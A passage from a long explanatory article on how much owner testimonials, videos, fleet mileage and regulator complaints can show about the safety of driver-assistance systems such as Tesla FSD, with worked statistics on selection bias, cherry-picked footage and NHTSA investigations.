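Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, acknowledged in the exchange with Jones that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. He still found the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim is certainly too optimistic if it fails even when all the miles driven before the system changed are counted.

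One practical answer is to release each version in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose using safe operation so far to justify a limited amount of further operation, which then justifies more. This limits exposure to risk while confidence in the system is still low.

Showing that a system is safe also requires records of which software version drove which miles. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a log that tags every decision by a car's safety monitor with the software version and driving conditions. They also found that leaving out detail, such as whether an error was a missed hazard or a false alarm, can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

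The reset matters less for a very large fleet than for a small one, because a large fleet accumulates miles faster. According to figures quoted by Tesla's supporters and the press, total FSD miles rose from about 5.3 billion in October 2025 to 10 billion in May 2026, or roughly 670 million a month. If every car ran the same version, that version would pass 272 million miles in under two weeks.

### Which crashes today's fleets can measure

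The table applies the same formulas to crashes of different severity. Each rate is NHTSA's 2024 count of vehicles in crashes, as summarised by the National Safety Council (NSC), divided by NHTSA's figure of 3.29 trillion miles for that year.

| Severity | US vehicles involved per million miles | Clean miles needed to bound the rate at the US average | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
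| Police-reported | 3.32 | 0.9 million | 37 million |
| With an injury | 0.93 | 3.2 million | 133 million |
| Fatal | 0.017 | 177 million | 7.3 billion |

The final column uses the same 80% chance of detection as the 11-billion-mile figure. The fatal row is lower because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, and a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle.

Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study were plenty for comparing police-reported crashes. Over that distance, an average fleet would have had about 166 vehicles in such crashes. About 47 would have been in crashes with an injury, which is enough to reveal a large difference in injury crashes but not a 20% one. Serious injuries are harder to compare because only 10 or 11 would be expected at the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, 0.21 per million miles. The expected number of fatal crashes is 0.8,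 and an average fleet would have had none 43% of the time, so that mileage could not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

At the national rate, about 1.7 vehicles would be expected in fatal crashes over Comma.ai's 100 million miles, so even a verified count of zero would not show with the usual 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Over Super Cruise's billion miles, the expected number would be about 17, and probably fewer on highways. That should be enough for a useful bound on its fatal-crash rate if GM published a complete count.

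FSD's 10 billion miles would be expected to include about 170 fatal crashes. Tesla therefore has enough mileage to detect a 20% difference even in fatal crashes, at least for FSD and its drivers combined, averaged over many versions. More miles would now do little for Tesla's case, but a complete crash count, separated by version, and a fair baseline would help.

A fleet operator can measure its rate of minor crashes within a few million miles, but the rate for human drivers is uncertain because about half of all crashes go unreported.

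## Why does a good experience behind the wheel say so little?

Owners together drive far more than any test team, so their experience would be strong evidence if they noticed and reported every problem. But they don't notice or report every problem, for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with dishonesty. Most of these reasons make a system look safer than it is, though a few make it look less safe.

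### The driver corrects the car

A driver who brakes in time can avoid a crash whether or not the software detected the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers, in which driver assistance switched off and the driver took control. The recording software was based on openpilot, but the carmaker's own system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips.

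The review covered 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a very small gap or a strong reaction from the driver. In 323 of these, the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323, the video shows a vehicle that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. It's unclear from the recordings whether a sensor or some other part was at fault. In 40% of the 323, after the driver took over, the car got so close that it would have hit the vehicle ahead within two seconds if neither had changed speed.

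Nobody can say how many of these cases would have ended in a crash, because the driver stepped in. Some of the systems might have braked late but hard enough to avoid one. The clips also can't be used to calculate a rate of such failures per mile, since many came from volunteers. But they show the kind of intervention that testimonials can easily leave out. People brake for slowing traffic in every car they drive, so an owner has little reason to remember doing it once more as a software failure.

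How readily drivers step in also depends on the system's design. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports on a survey of 1,260 owners, some of whom had systems that stay on when the driver adjusts the steering. These owners were 40% to 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that most people would find unnerving. The survey covers what people said they would do, not what they did, but it suggests that two systems with equally good software could give their owners quite different experiences.

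### Where owners switch it on

Owners choose where and when the system drives. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in the first half of 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Most had FSD Beta as well as Autopilot. One driver had counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Another used FSD Beta only where supervising it would take little energy, and a third switched it off when a trip began to feel dangerous.

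Drivers often take over in places where the system has failed before. This is sensible, and roughly what a Level 2 driver ought to do, but it also keeps the system away from the places where it does worst. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake on one pass in ten at one of the 20 junctions on an owner's commute. After the second mistake, the owner starts driving that junction by hand. The next six months are trouble-free, and the owner may well post on a forum that the system has improved, although the software would still make the same mistake.

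Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the result "easy miles". One of his examples is sun glare, where FSD reportedly turns off and leaves a human to drive in conditions that are also hard for humans. Separating highways from other roads removes only part of this effect, because any road has easy and difficult moments.

Koopman also divided Tesla's total of 6.4 billion FSD miles by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped for it, which gives about 2,200 miles per car. Many of those cars never had the feature activated, so people who use FSD must average more. Still, the figure suggests that a lot of the driving in these cars is done without it.

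Owners don't always choose easy roads, though. In Nordhoff's interviews, 48 people mentioned using Autopilot on roads or in conditions that Tesla had not designed it for, sometimes out of curiosity. Such use would tend to make Autopilot's record look worse than it would on suitable roads.

### Who is left to write the reviews

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when recorded drives, drivers or events differ systematically from unrecorded ones. It begins with who buys the car, before anyone posts about driving it. Brandon, the enthusiast who answered partly from his own experience, pointed out that Tesla owners tend to be older, more experienced and careful with an expensive purchase. Such people should have fewer crashes in any car.

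Some buyers stop using the system. One driver told Nordhoff and colleagues that FSD Beta was so much work that using it made no sense. People who stop have no new drives to describe, so satisfied users write a growing share of the reports. The interviewees in that study came from forums and social media. They had used Autopilot for more than two years on average, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers.

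People who crash may also stop posting about their cars. They may be injured, embarrassed or in a dispute with an insurer, or they may no longer own the car, and anyone who died can't post.

At the national rate, about 4% of people who drive 12,000 miles a year are in a police-reported crash. Suppose drivers using a certain system crash at twice that rate, so that 800 of its 10,000 owners crash in a year. If one in five of the owners who didn't crash writes a post about the system, but only one in 50 of those who did, there will be 1,840 posts from the first group and 16 from the second. A reader who counts every post will find 16 crashes among 1,856 owners, or 0.9%, which is less than a quarter of the national rate even though the system's true rate is double the national one.

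In general, if a share q of owners crash and they post k times as often as the others, the share of crashes among the posts is:

apparent share = kq / (1 − q + kq)

The total number of owners does not appear in the formula, so a larger forum would be just as misleading. Readers could correct the figure if they knew k, but finding k requires a list of all the owners and all their crashes, which would make the forum unnecessary.

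The one-tenth is an assumption, and k could also be above 1, because angry people write complaints and a dramatic crash attracts attention. If owners who crashed posted twice as often as the others, crashes would make up 15% of the posts, nearly double the true 8%. Complaints collected by a critic can therefore misrepresent the crash rate, just as praise collected by a supporter can.

### Posts that depend on earlier posts

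The example treats every post as separate evidence, but forum members read each other's posts before writing their own. Economists use a simple model called an information cascade to show the possible effects.

Suppose that each owner's experience correctly indicates whether a system is safe two times in three. Owners take turns posting "safe" or "unsafe" after reading the earlier posts, and go by their own experience when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two posts agree, the third owner and everyone after should go along with them, even if their own experience suggests otherwise, because two reports outweigh one. The first two posts are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, the next two owners are in the same position as the first two.

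The forum therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, no matter how many people join. If 1,000 owners had each written down a verdict before reading anyone else's, the majority verdict would almost never have been wrong.

Real forums should be more informative than the model implies, since posts contain details as well as verdicts and some members enjoy disagreeing. But the model shows how 1,000 matching posts can contain little more information than the first two, even if nobody lies. After reading 40 positive posts, an owner who has had a frightening drive may wonder whether the camera was dirty and decide not to post about the drive.

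Loyalty and money can add to the effect. Tesla gave presidents of its owners' clubs, among others, early access to FSD Beta, so some of the first people who could describe it were already prominent Tesla fans. Some forum members own Tesla shares and would lose money if bad news spread. Ross Gerber, who tweeted the zero-crash claim, was an investor. People who bet against the shares have the opposite motive.

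Openpilot's users can't buy comma.ai shares on a stock exchange, but many installed the device themselves and some contribute code, so criticism may feel personal. It is hard to say how strongly any of this affects what people post, because readers can't tell whether a post's author owns shares or who decided not to post.

### Comfort, trust and attention

Much of the praise for these systems is about how relaxing they are, which is a real benefit and could plausibly make driving safer. In Nordhoff's interviews, 33 people said Autopilot reduced their stress and 15 said it made them less aggressive, including one with reckless-driving charges. But IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats". The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan cars that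 had been on the road for some years, so it may not apply to the newest systems.

Comfort can also reduce attention. Of the 103 people interviewed, 46 talked about taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot on, and one claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. FSD Beta drove much worse at the time, and interviewees compared it to a drunk toddler, but it kept them alert, and 31 said it left them better prepared to take over. A comparison based on testimonials would have strongly favored Autopilot, even though people supervised it less.

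Another 47 said that Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic around them. They may be right, because a driver who doesn't have to keep the car in its lane has more time to look around. But people are bad at noticing their own inattention. A driver who was reading email when a cyclist swerved may never know it happened.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested what happens when attentive drivers have come to trust a car. They had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle around a test track almost without fault. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The test car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. It did nothing for the other 76, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

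The usual remedies didn't prevent crashes. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and 60 of the 76 were told in training that the system would not detect certain obstacles. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but no such requirement. Many of those who crashed had expected the car to act, or realised too late that it wouldn't.

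Victor and colleagues asked the drivers in the last two experiments how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. Some who crashed said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and distance well, and one said that it "never felt unsafe at any point". The drivers gave their ratings after the event, so some may have been justifying their actions. Still, the kind of smooth half hour that would make a good testimonial was part of the reason they gave for not braking.

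The 28% does not predict what would happen on a public road. The drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and hitting a bag on a test track is not very frightening. It also matters that the car gave no warning. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a test-track experiment in which the car asked drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them avoided it, even though they had not needed to supervise the car beforehand. People seem able to take over when the system tells them to, but they do worse when they have to notice for themselves that it has failed, as a Level 2 driver must be ready to do.

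More recent studies have followed drivers for longer. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, lent 29 people a Volvo with driver assistance for four weeks and filmed them on highways. The table, from the preprint's data, shows the percentage of driving time in which they were also using their hands and eyes for something else, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

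| Group | Assistance on, weeks 1–2 | Assistance on, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B seem to fit the idea that attention falls as drivers get used to a system. At first they were less distracted with assistance on than without it, and by the end they were more distracted. But in the last two weeks group A used the assistance for only about an hour and group B for just over half an hour. Group A's increase was also not statistically significant. Group C used it for nearly 26 hours over the month and was highly distracted from the start. Reagan and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that assistance is associated with distraction than that the distraction grows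 week by week.

Other evidence does suggest that drivers' behavior changes over time. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers may at first be more attentive with Level 2 automation than without it, but that their attention fell after about six weeks of practice, at least on undemanding roads. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes 14 people, all new to such systems, who used Autopilot for a month. According to Malay Mail (2024), they set off 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, which a driver can do without looking up.

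Trust can grow much faster than the evidence justifies. Even a year without a crash barely distinguishes a normal system from one ten times as dangerous, so a single uneventful commute should hardly change an owner's trust in the system. Yet *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, found a clear rise in trust within four 25-minute drives.

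In one simulator study, 45 participants made five drives through a city, with a monitor that warned them if they looked away too long. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the end of the fifth drive, when it failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier without any warning. Nineteen of the 22 reacted only after passing the sign, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the barrier. The system had prompted the other 23 to take over in five situations on every drive. They trusted it less and reacted faster when it failed, although one still crashed.

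Total time with eyes off the road didn't rise significantly over the five drives, probably because the monitor enforced a limit. So looking at the road was again not enough. Nkusi and colleagues staged the failure only on the last drive, so they can't show that the same people would have reacted sooner on the first. But the difference between the groups suggests that a system that regularly prompts drivers to help may keep them better prepared than one that almost never does, even though the second will probably get better reviews.

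*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, also linked higher trust to less monitoring. On real roads, trust could also affect whether people drive at all. Brandon argued that a driver who is going to fall asleep anyway is much safer with Autopilot on, but that having Autopilot might persuade more people to drive when tired or drunk. In Nordhoff's interviews, one driver found Autopilot handy after "a few too many drinks", and another felt safer using it at night when very tired. Both presumably got home and counted those trips in Autopilot's favour.

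### Why more owners don't average out the errors

A supporter could accept all this about individual owners but still trust the combined judgment of hundreds of thousands of them. Some owners are too generous and others too harsh, the supporter could argue, so their errors should cancel out.

Some of them do. Each owner's estimate of how often a system makes dangerous mistakes has three parts:

estimate = true rate + shared bias + individual error

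Averaging owners' estimates shrinks their individual errors. If those errors are independent and typically about s in size, they leave an error of about s/√n in the average of n estimates, so averaging 100 times as many estimates makes this error ten times smaller. Averaging does not reduce the bias that all the estimates share.

Suppose a system makes 40 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles. Owners report 30 too few on average, because they avoid the worst junctions, look away or don't count their own routine braking. Their individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 100 owners' estimates would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 mistakes. With 10,000 owners, the interval would be about 9.6 to 10.4. Surveying more owners narrows the interval, but the average remains about 30 too low.

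Adding critics to the average doesn't reliably fix this. Even if their bias runs in the opposite direction, it would cancel the supporters' bias only if the two were equally strong and equally common.

A bias does less damage to a comparison of two systems if it affects both equally. In the posting example, 8% of owners crashed, but the posts suggested 0.9%. If 4% of a second system's owners crashed, the same posting habits would suggest 0.4%. Both estimates are far too low, but their ratio is about right. So if the owners of two systems drove and posted alike, their forums could show which system was safer. That assumption is doubtful when comparing people who installed openpilot in a Toyota themselves with people whose Cadillac came with Super Cruise.

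## What can a video or a side-by-side comparison show?

A video avoids one weakness of a testimonial, because viewers can see what the car did instead of relying on the owner's memory. How much they learn depends largely on whether the car failed or succeeded.

If an unedited video shows a car running a red light with the system on, the system can run red lights, at least with that software and in those conditions. Any number of good drives would not disprove this. A video of the car stopping correctly shows only that it can stop. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ten successes in a row rule out rates above 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5%. These limits hold only if the uploader posted every attempt.

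### Clean takes from a bad system

If a system fails on a share f of drives, the chance of at least one clean drive in n attempts is 1 − f^n. A system that fails on 80% of drives therefore has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one clean drive in ten attempts. Even a system that fails on 95% of drives has a 40% chance.

The same footage can be good or nearly worthless evidence, depending on how the uploader chose it. One system might fail on 80% of drives and another on 1%. If an owner announces a single drive beforehand and posts whatever happens, a clean video is about five times as likely with the better system (99% against 20%). If the owner posts the best of ten drives, a clean video is only 1.12 times as likely. Viewers usually can't tell how the owner chose the video.

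This selection can happen even if everyone is honest. A thousand owners could each film one drive, and those with clean drives might be more eager to post. Some early testers also had a reason to stay positive. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) describes how James Locke, the founder of a Tesla owners' club, tweeted that a new FSD version still needed a lot of work. Musk replied that people shouldn't ask for early access "and then complain". Locke apologised, and two days later he called the software "amazing".

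Selection affects failure videos too. A system that fails once in 10,000 drives would fail about 100 times in a million drives, enough for a frightening compilation.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through California streets. Its caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Almost six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the video did not show what Autopilot could do in a production car at the time. According to Claims Journal (2023), he said the car followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping, and drivers had to take over during test runs. A test car also hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself.

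Tesla's 2016 filing with California's DMV gives some idea of how much driving may be behind footage with no disengagements. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris) reports that Tesla recorded 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every three miles. Nearly all came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. At that rate, a ten-mile drive has only about a 4% chance of needing no disengagement. But in 55 such drives, which total 550 miles, the chance that at least one needs none is about 87%.

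Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". That is reasonable for a prototype demonstration, and The Drive says Musk reportedly told staff that the publicity would show a future ability. But the caption was in the present tense, and Musk promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

### The clips sent to European regulators

Tesla also used video when it applied for approval of FSD in Europe, where it now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reported in October that the Netherlands and seven other countries had approved the system nationally. EU member states may vote on it on 15 December 2026, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group.

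The "Video Clip Evidence" section of Tesla's dossier includes clips of last-second collision avoidance, bad weather and heavy traffic. Tesla says FSD was on throughout every clip, and that its engineering drivers never intervened in the demonstrations they filmed. It doesn't explain how it chose the clips. If it picked only drives without interventions, viewers would see none, however common interventions were. Tesla's engineering fleet had driven nearly a million miles in Europe with FSD, so an hour of good footage should have been easy to find.

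Tesla offers the clips as "qualitative validation" alongside statistics, including a comparison of crash rates across its fleet. The clips illustrate what FSD can do, such as handle a roundabout or give way to a cyclist. Those of avoided collisions don't show whether an attentive driver would have avoided the same collision, or how often FSD misses a similar hazard.

### Rehearsing for the public

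A developer can make a drive without mistakes more likely by preparing before the demonstration is filmed. In October 2024 Musk showed an invited audience about 20 Cybercabs, prototype taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, driving around a film studio's lot. Two former employees told Reuters that for weeks beforehand staff drove the cars there every night from 6 p.m. until dawn to film the route. Workers then spent hundreds of hours labelling curbs and road markings in the footage.

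Former employees told Reuters that Tesla did similar work before launching its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. For months Tesla filmed traffic lights, signs and other features in a small zone, and staff labelled the footage to train the software for that zone. The labelling department in Utah doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, so this account comes only from former staff.

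It is reasonable to prepare a car for the streets where it will work, and Waymo maps cities before launching in them. A good ride in one part of Austin is evidence about how the car drives there. But Musk has said that Tesla's software can work anywhere without such mapping, and a prepared route can't test that claim. Even 100 clean runs in a row on such a route would show only that a good video wasn't a lucky take. The car might still do much worse on a street it had never been trained for.

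### The critics' videos

The Dawn Project campaigns to ban FSD and publishes videos of its failures. The group's backer, Dan O'Dowd, runs Green Hills Software, which competes in automated-vehicle software. In August 2022 the group released an advertisement in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a stationary child-sized dummy three times. Electrek objected that FSD had never been engaged, citing the car's screen, which did not look as it should with FSD on.

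*Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that raw footage released later appeared to show that FSD was on, and that the test driver swore it was. Other Tesla owners then tried the test with their own dummies. Some cars avoided the dummy and others hit it.

The cars that avoided the dummy are evidence against O'Dowd's tweet that Teslas using FSD would "indiscriminately mow down children", but they don't refute the collisions, which other owners had now reproduced. Tesla's lawyers demanded that the group remove the video, which they said misrepresented the technology. According to Hetzner, they defended FSD partly by citing "experiences shared by our customers", which are no better than the videos as evidence of how often it fails.

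The group's 2025 test gave stronger evidence. *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that in all eight runs, a car on FSD passed a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and hit a dummy crossing the road. If those were the only attempts, the failure rate in that exact set-up is at least 69%, with 95% confidence.

Commenters objected that the car, travelling at about 20 mph, had braked and that no human could have stopped in time. Others suggested the car could tell a dummy from a child. Neither objection explains why the car drove past the bus. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen internal clips of FSD failing to stop for school buses, so the failure was not unique to a staged test.

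In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a test in which a Model Y on Autopilot drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. A Lexus with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, passed Rober's tests. Dnistran (2025) explains in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* that critics complained that Rober had used Autopilot instead of FSD and had filmed several takes. They also pointed out that Luminar, a lidar company, had supplied the Lexus.

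Another critic alleged that Rober had switched Autopilot off before the impact. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that Rober posted raw footage, said Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the wall, and denied touching the pedals. At 30 frames per second, that is just over half a second. Electrek concluded that Autopilot had disengaged itself. Tesla would count such a crash against Autopilot, because it includes crashes in which the system disengaged within five seconds before impact.

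The complaint about Autopilot was fair, so another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD. An older Model Y never detected the wall, and Paul had to brake every time. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, computer and software stopped every time. MotorBiscuit, a car news site, adds that the Cybertruck runs took place in the evening, so the light was different too. The Model Y runs show that at least one version of FSD had the same weakness as Autopilot. The Cybertruck runs suggest that Tesla may have fixed it, but they can't show which change made the difference.

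Painted walls across roads are also extremely rare. The danger from a particular failure depends on three things:

crashes per mile = how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it × how often the driver doesn't prevent the crash

A staged test can estimate only how often the system fails. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so failing to stop for one matters far more than failing to detect a painted wall.

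### Two systems side by side

Rober's video was also a side-by-side comparison, a format popular with fans of rival systems. Comparisons are even easier to cherry-pick than single drives, because the filmmaker needs only one pair in which the favourite does well and the rival does badly.

If the favourite system fails on 60% of drives and its rival on 40%, the favourite will succeed while the rival fails in 16% of paired drives (0.4 × 0.4). Over ten pairs, there is an 83% chance of getting at least one video in which the worse system wins.

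An honest filmmaker who posts the first pair still has a lot to control.

| What may differ | How it can affect the result | How a tester could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A developer may have trained one system on those streets | An outsider picks the route |
| Traffic | One car meets a cyclist and the other doesn't | Many runs, with the cars taking turns to go first |
| Time | One car faces low sun or rush hour | Both cars cover the same hours |
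| Software version | One system is a year out of date | Use current versions and record them |
| Number of attempts | The pair may be the best of many | Publish every attempt |
| Editing | Cuts can hide a takeover | Film continuously, including the screen and pedals |
| Driver's readiness to intervene | A cautious driver takes over sooner | The same drivers use both cars, with a written rule for taking over |

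The driver's readiness to take over is probably the hardest of these to judge from a video. Suppose two cars with identical systems approach stopped traffic, and both systems would brake two seconds before impact. If one driver takes over three seconds before impact and the other waits until one second before, the first system appears to need the driver to intervene and the second appears to cope. On public roads, this kind of comparison makes the system with the less careful driver look better.

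### What would make a filmed drive a test

A filmed drive becomes a test when the tester fixes the route and the scoring rule in advance, repeats the drive and publishes every attempt. The scoring rule has to come first because almost any takeover can look unnecessary afterwards to someone who wants the system to pass. The tester has to repeat the drive because a single run, even if honestly reported, is little evidence of the failure rate.

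The person operating the car should have no stake in the result. Ideally, that person or another outsider would also choose the route and keep it secret from the developer until the test was over, since a developer who knows the route can train the system for it.

Consumer Reports met several of these conditions in its comparison of 18 systems. Rober and the Dawn Project chose their own hazards, and outsiders can't be sure that they published every run.

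### Tesla's fixed routes in six cities

The European dossier also contains a study that is much closer to a proper test than its video clips. Between June and November 2025, drivers trained by Tesla used FSD on 611 drives along set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it had not trained FSD on them.

Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, counted as one test. The car failed if the driver had to disengage FSD to keep the drive safe or prevent a traffic violation. The categories add up to 233,021 tests and 2,267 failures, a pass rate of 99.0%. FSD passed all 1,181 tests of giving way to trams, 97.5% of those at traffic lights, and about 93% of those involving stop signs or bus lanes.

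The pass rate is so high partly because an average run included 381 tests. There were 3.7 failures per run, although one disengagement can count as a failure in several categories, such as a traffic light and its intersection. Traffic lights alone account for 846 failures. If each of those was a separate disengagement and every other failure duplicated one of them, there would still be about 1.4 disengagements per run.

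If the disengagements were spread at random, between 2% and 25% of runs would have had none. That would give Tesla roughly 15 to 150 such runs to choose from for a video. Tesla counted only disengagements within the listed scenarios, so the actual number of times drivers took over may be higher.

Tesla also reports that no safety-critical events occurred. This is hard to reconcile with its definition of failure, unless every failure concerned traffic law or Tesla uses "safety-critical" in a narrower sense. Either way, the result reflects the combined performance of FSD and its trained drivers.

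The confidence intervals are also too narrow, at least for judging FSD on other streets. Tesla gives a 95% interval of 99.15% to 99.28% for intersections, as if its 73,230 tests were independent. Many of those tests were repeat visits to the same intersections, and drivers covered the Barcelona route 184 times. Tesla acknowledges that the routes are not statistically representative of the conditions in which FSD is meant to work.

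Still, Tesla defined what counted as a pass, repeated the routes and published failures, none of which it did for its clips. The test's main weakness is its lack of independence, because Tesla chose the routes, trained the drivers and scored the results. A driver who hopes the system will pass may wait a little longer before taking over.

A regulator could run or check such tests itself, but this costs money, and the developer may resist. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle authority to scale back its review of FSD and objected to a €365,000 bill.

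## When are owners' reports and videos useful evidence?

Regulators can't test every road in every condition, but owners' reports and videos can help them choose where to look. A good report can show that a hazard exists, describe how it arises and justify an investigation, even though it can't show how often the hazard occurs.

A few videos can be enough to prompt a regulator's review. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones and sent links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. Three videos are far too few to estimate how often a fleet of about 1,000 cars speeds, but they are enough to justify checking.

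### How drug regulators use reports

Drug regulators work with similar evidence. A clinical trial may follow only a few thousand patients, so it can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial still can't rule out a rate of nearly one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Its staff search the reports for signals, which are patterns that justify further investigation but don't prove that the drug caused the side effects.

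The reports have no denominator. They leave out patients who took the drug without trouble, and nobody knows what share of side effects people report. But the regulator can still compare reports with each other, often with the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 25 of 500 reports about a drug (5%) mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. That is a reason to investigate, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the drug damages the liver, which might be in one patient in 100 or one in 100,000. Publicity can also raise the ratio by prompting more people to report that side effect.

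The same calculation could be misleading for driving systems. Complaints about FSD would probably mention red lights far more often than complaints about Super Cruise, partly because Super Cruise works on highways, which rarely have traffic lights.

Investigators can check the cause of a reported driving incident more easily than doctors can check whether a drug made a patient ill. The patient might have fallen ill anyway, so doctors are more confident that the drug was the cause if the symptoms stop when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient restarts it. Investigators can send a car back to the same junction many times, and the car's log may record what the software did on the day of the incident.

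### Red lights and wrong-way turns

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 44 complaints, 11 crash reports that Tesla had to file, and three media reports. Eighteen of the complaints were about red lights, and another 18 were about cars that entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

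The complaints were the source for only three of the 14 crashes on the list. Most of the complaints described violations that didn't end in a crash. Manufacturers don't have to report those, so NHTSA might not have heard of them without the complaints.

Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After talking to the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. In some incidents, the car apparently stopped fully and then drove into the intersection against the red light. This detail helps engineers because a car that stops and then goes has a different fault from one that never detects the light. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at Joppa, so a handful of reports probably made one intersection safer, though they couldn't show how FSD behaves at similar intersections elsewhere.

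The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = miles driven × violations per mile × share of violations reported

The Facebook post that Krajekian publicised, which claimed 97 million miles per violation, in effect assumed that drivers report every violation. NHTSA's 44 complaints over the post's 5.3 billion miles are consistent with FSD committing one violation about every 12 million miles if drivers report one in ten, or one about every 120,000 miles if they report one in 1,000.

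Owners probably report only a tiny share of traffic-light failures to federal regulators. Tesla's trained drivers recorded 846 such failures in 611 drives on fixed routes in Europe. The drivers prevented many of the violations, and European roads differ from American ones, but few owners would file a federal complaint each time they had to brake for a red light.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The increase doesn't show that FSD got worse, because news of the investigation may have prompted more owners to complain.

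The investigation was still active on 28 May 2026, when Reuters published its article on Tesla's safety claims. NHTSA had opened it as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must carry out a more detailed engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

Another FSD investigation, into crashes in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, reached that second stage in March 2026. By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it had learned of none of them through an owner's complaint.

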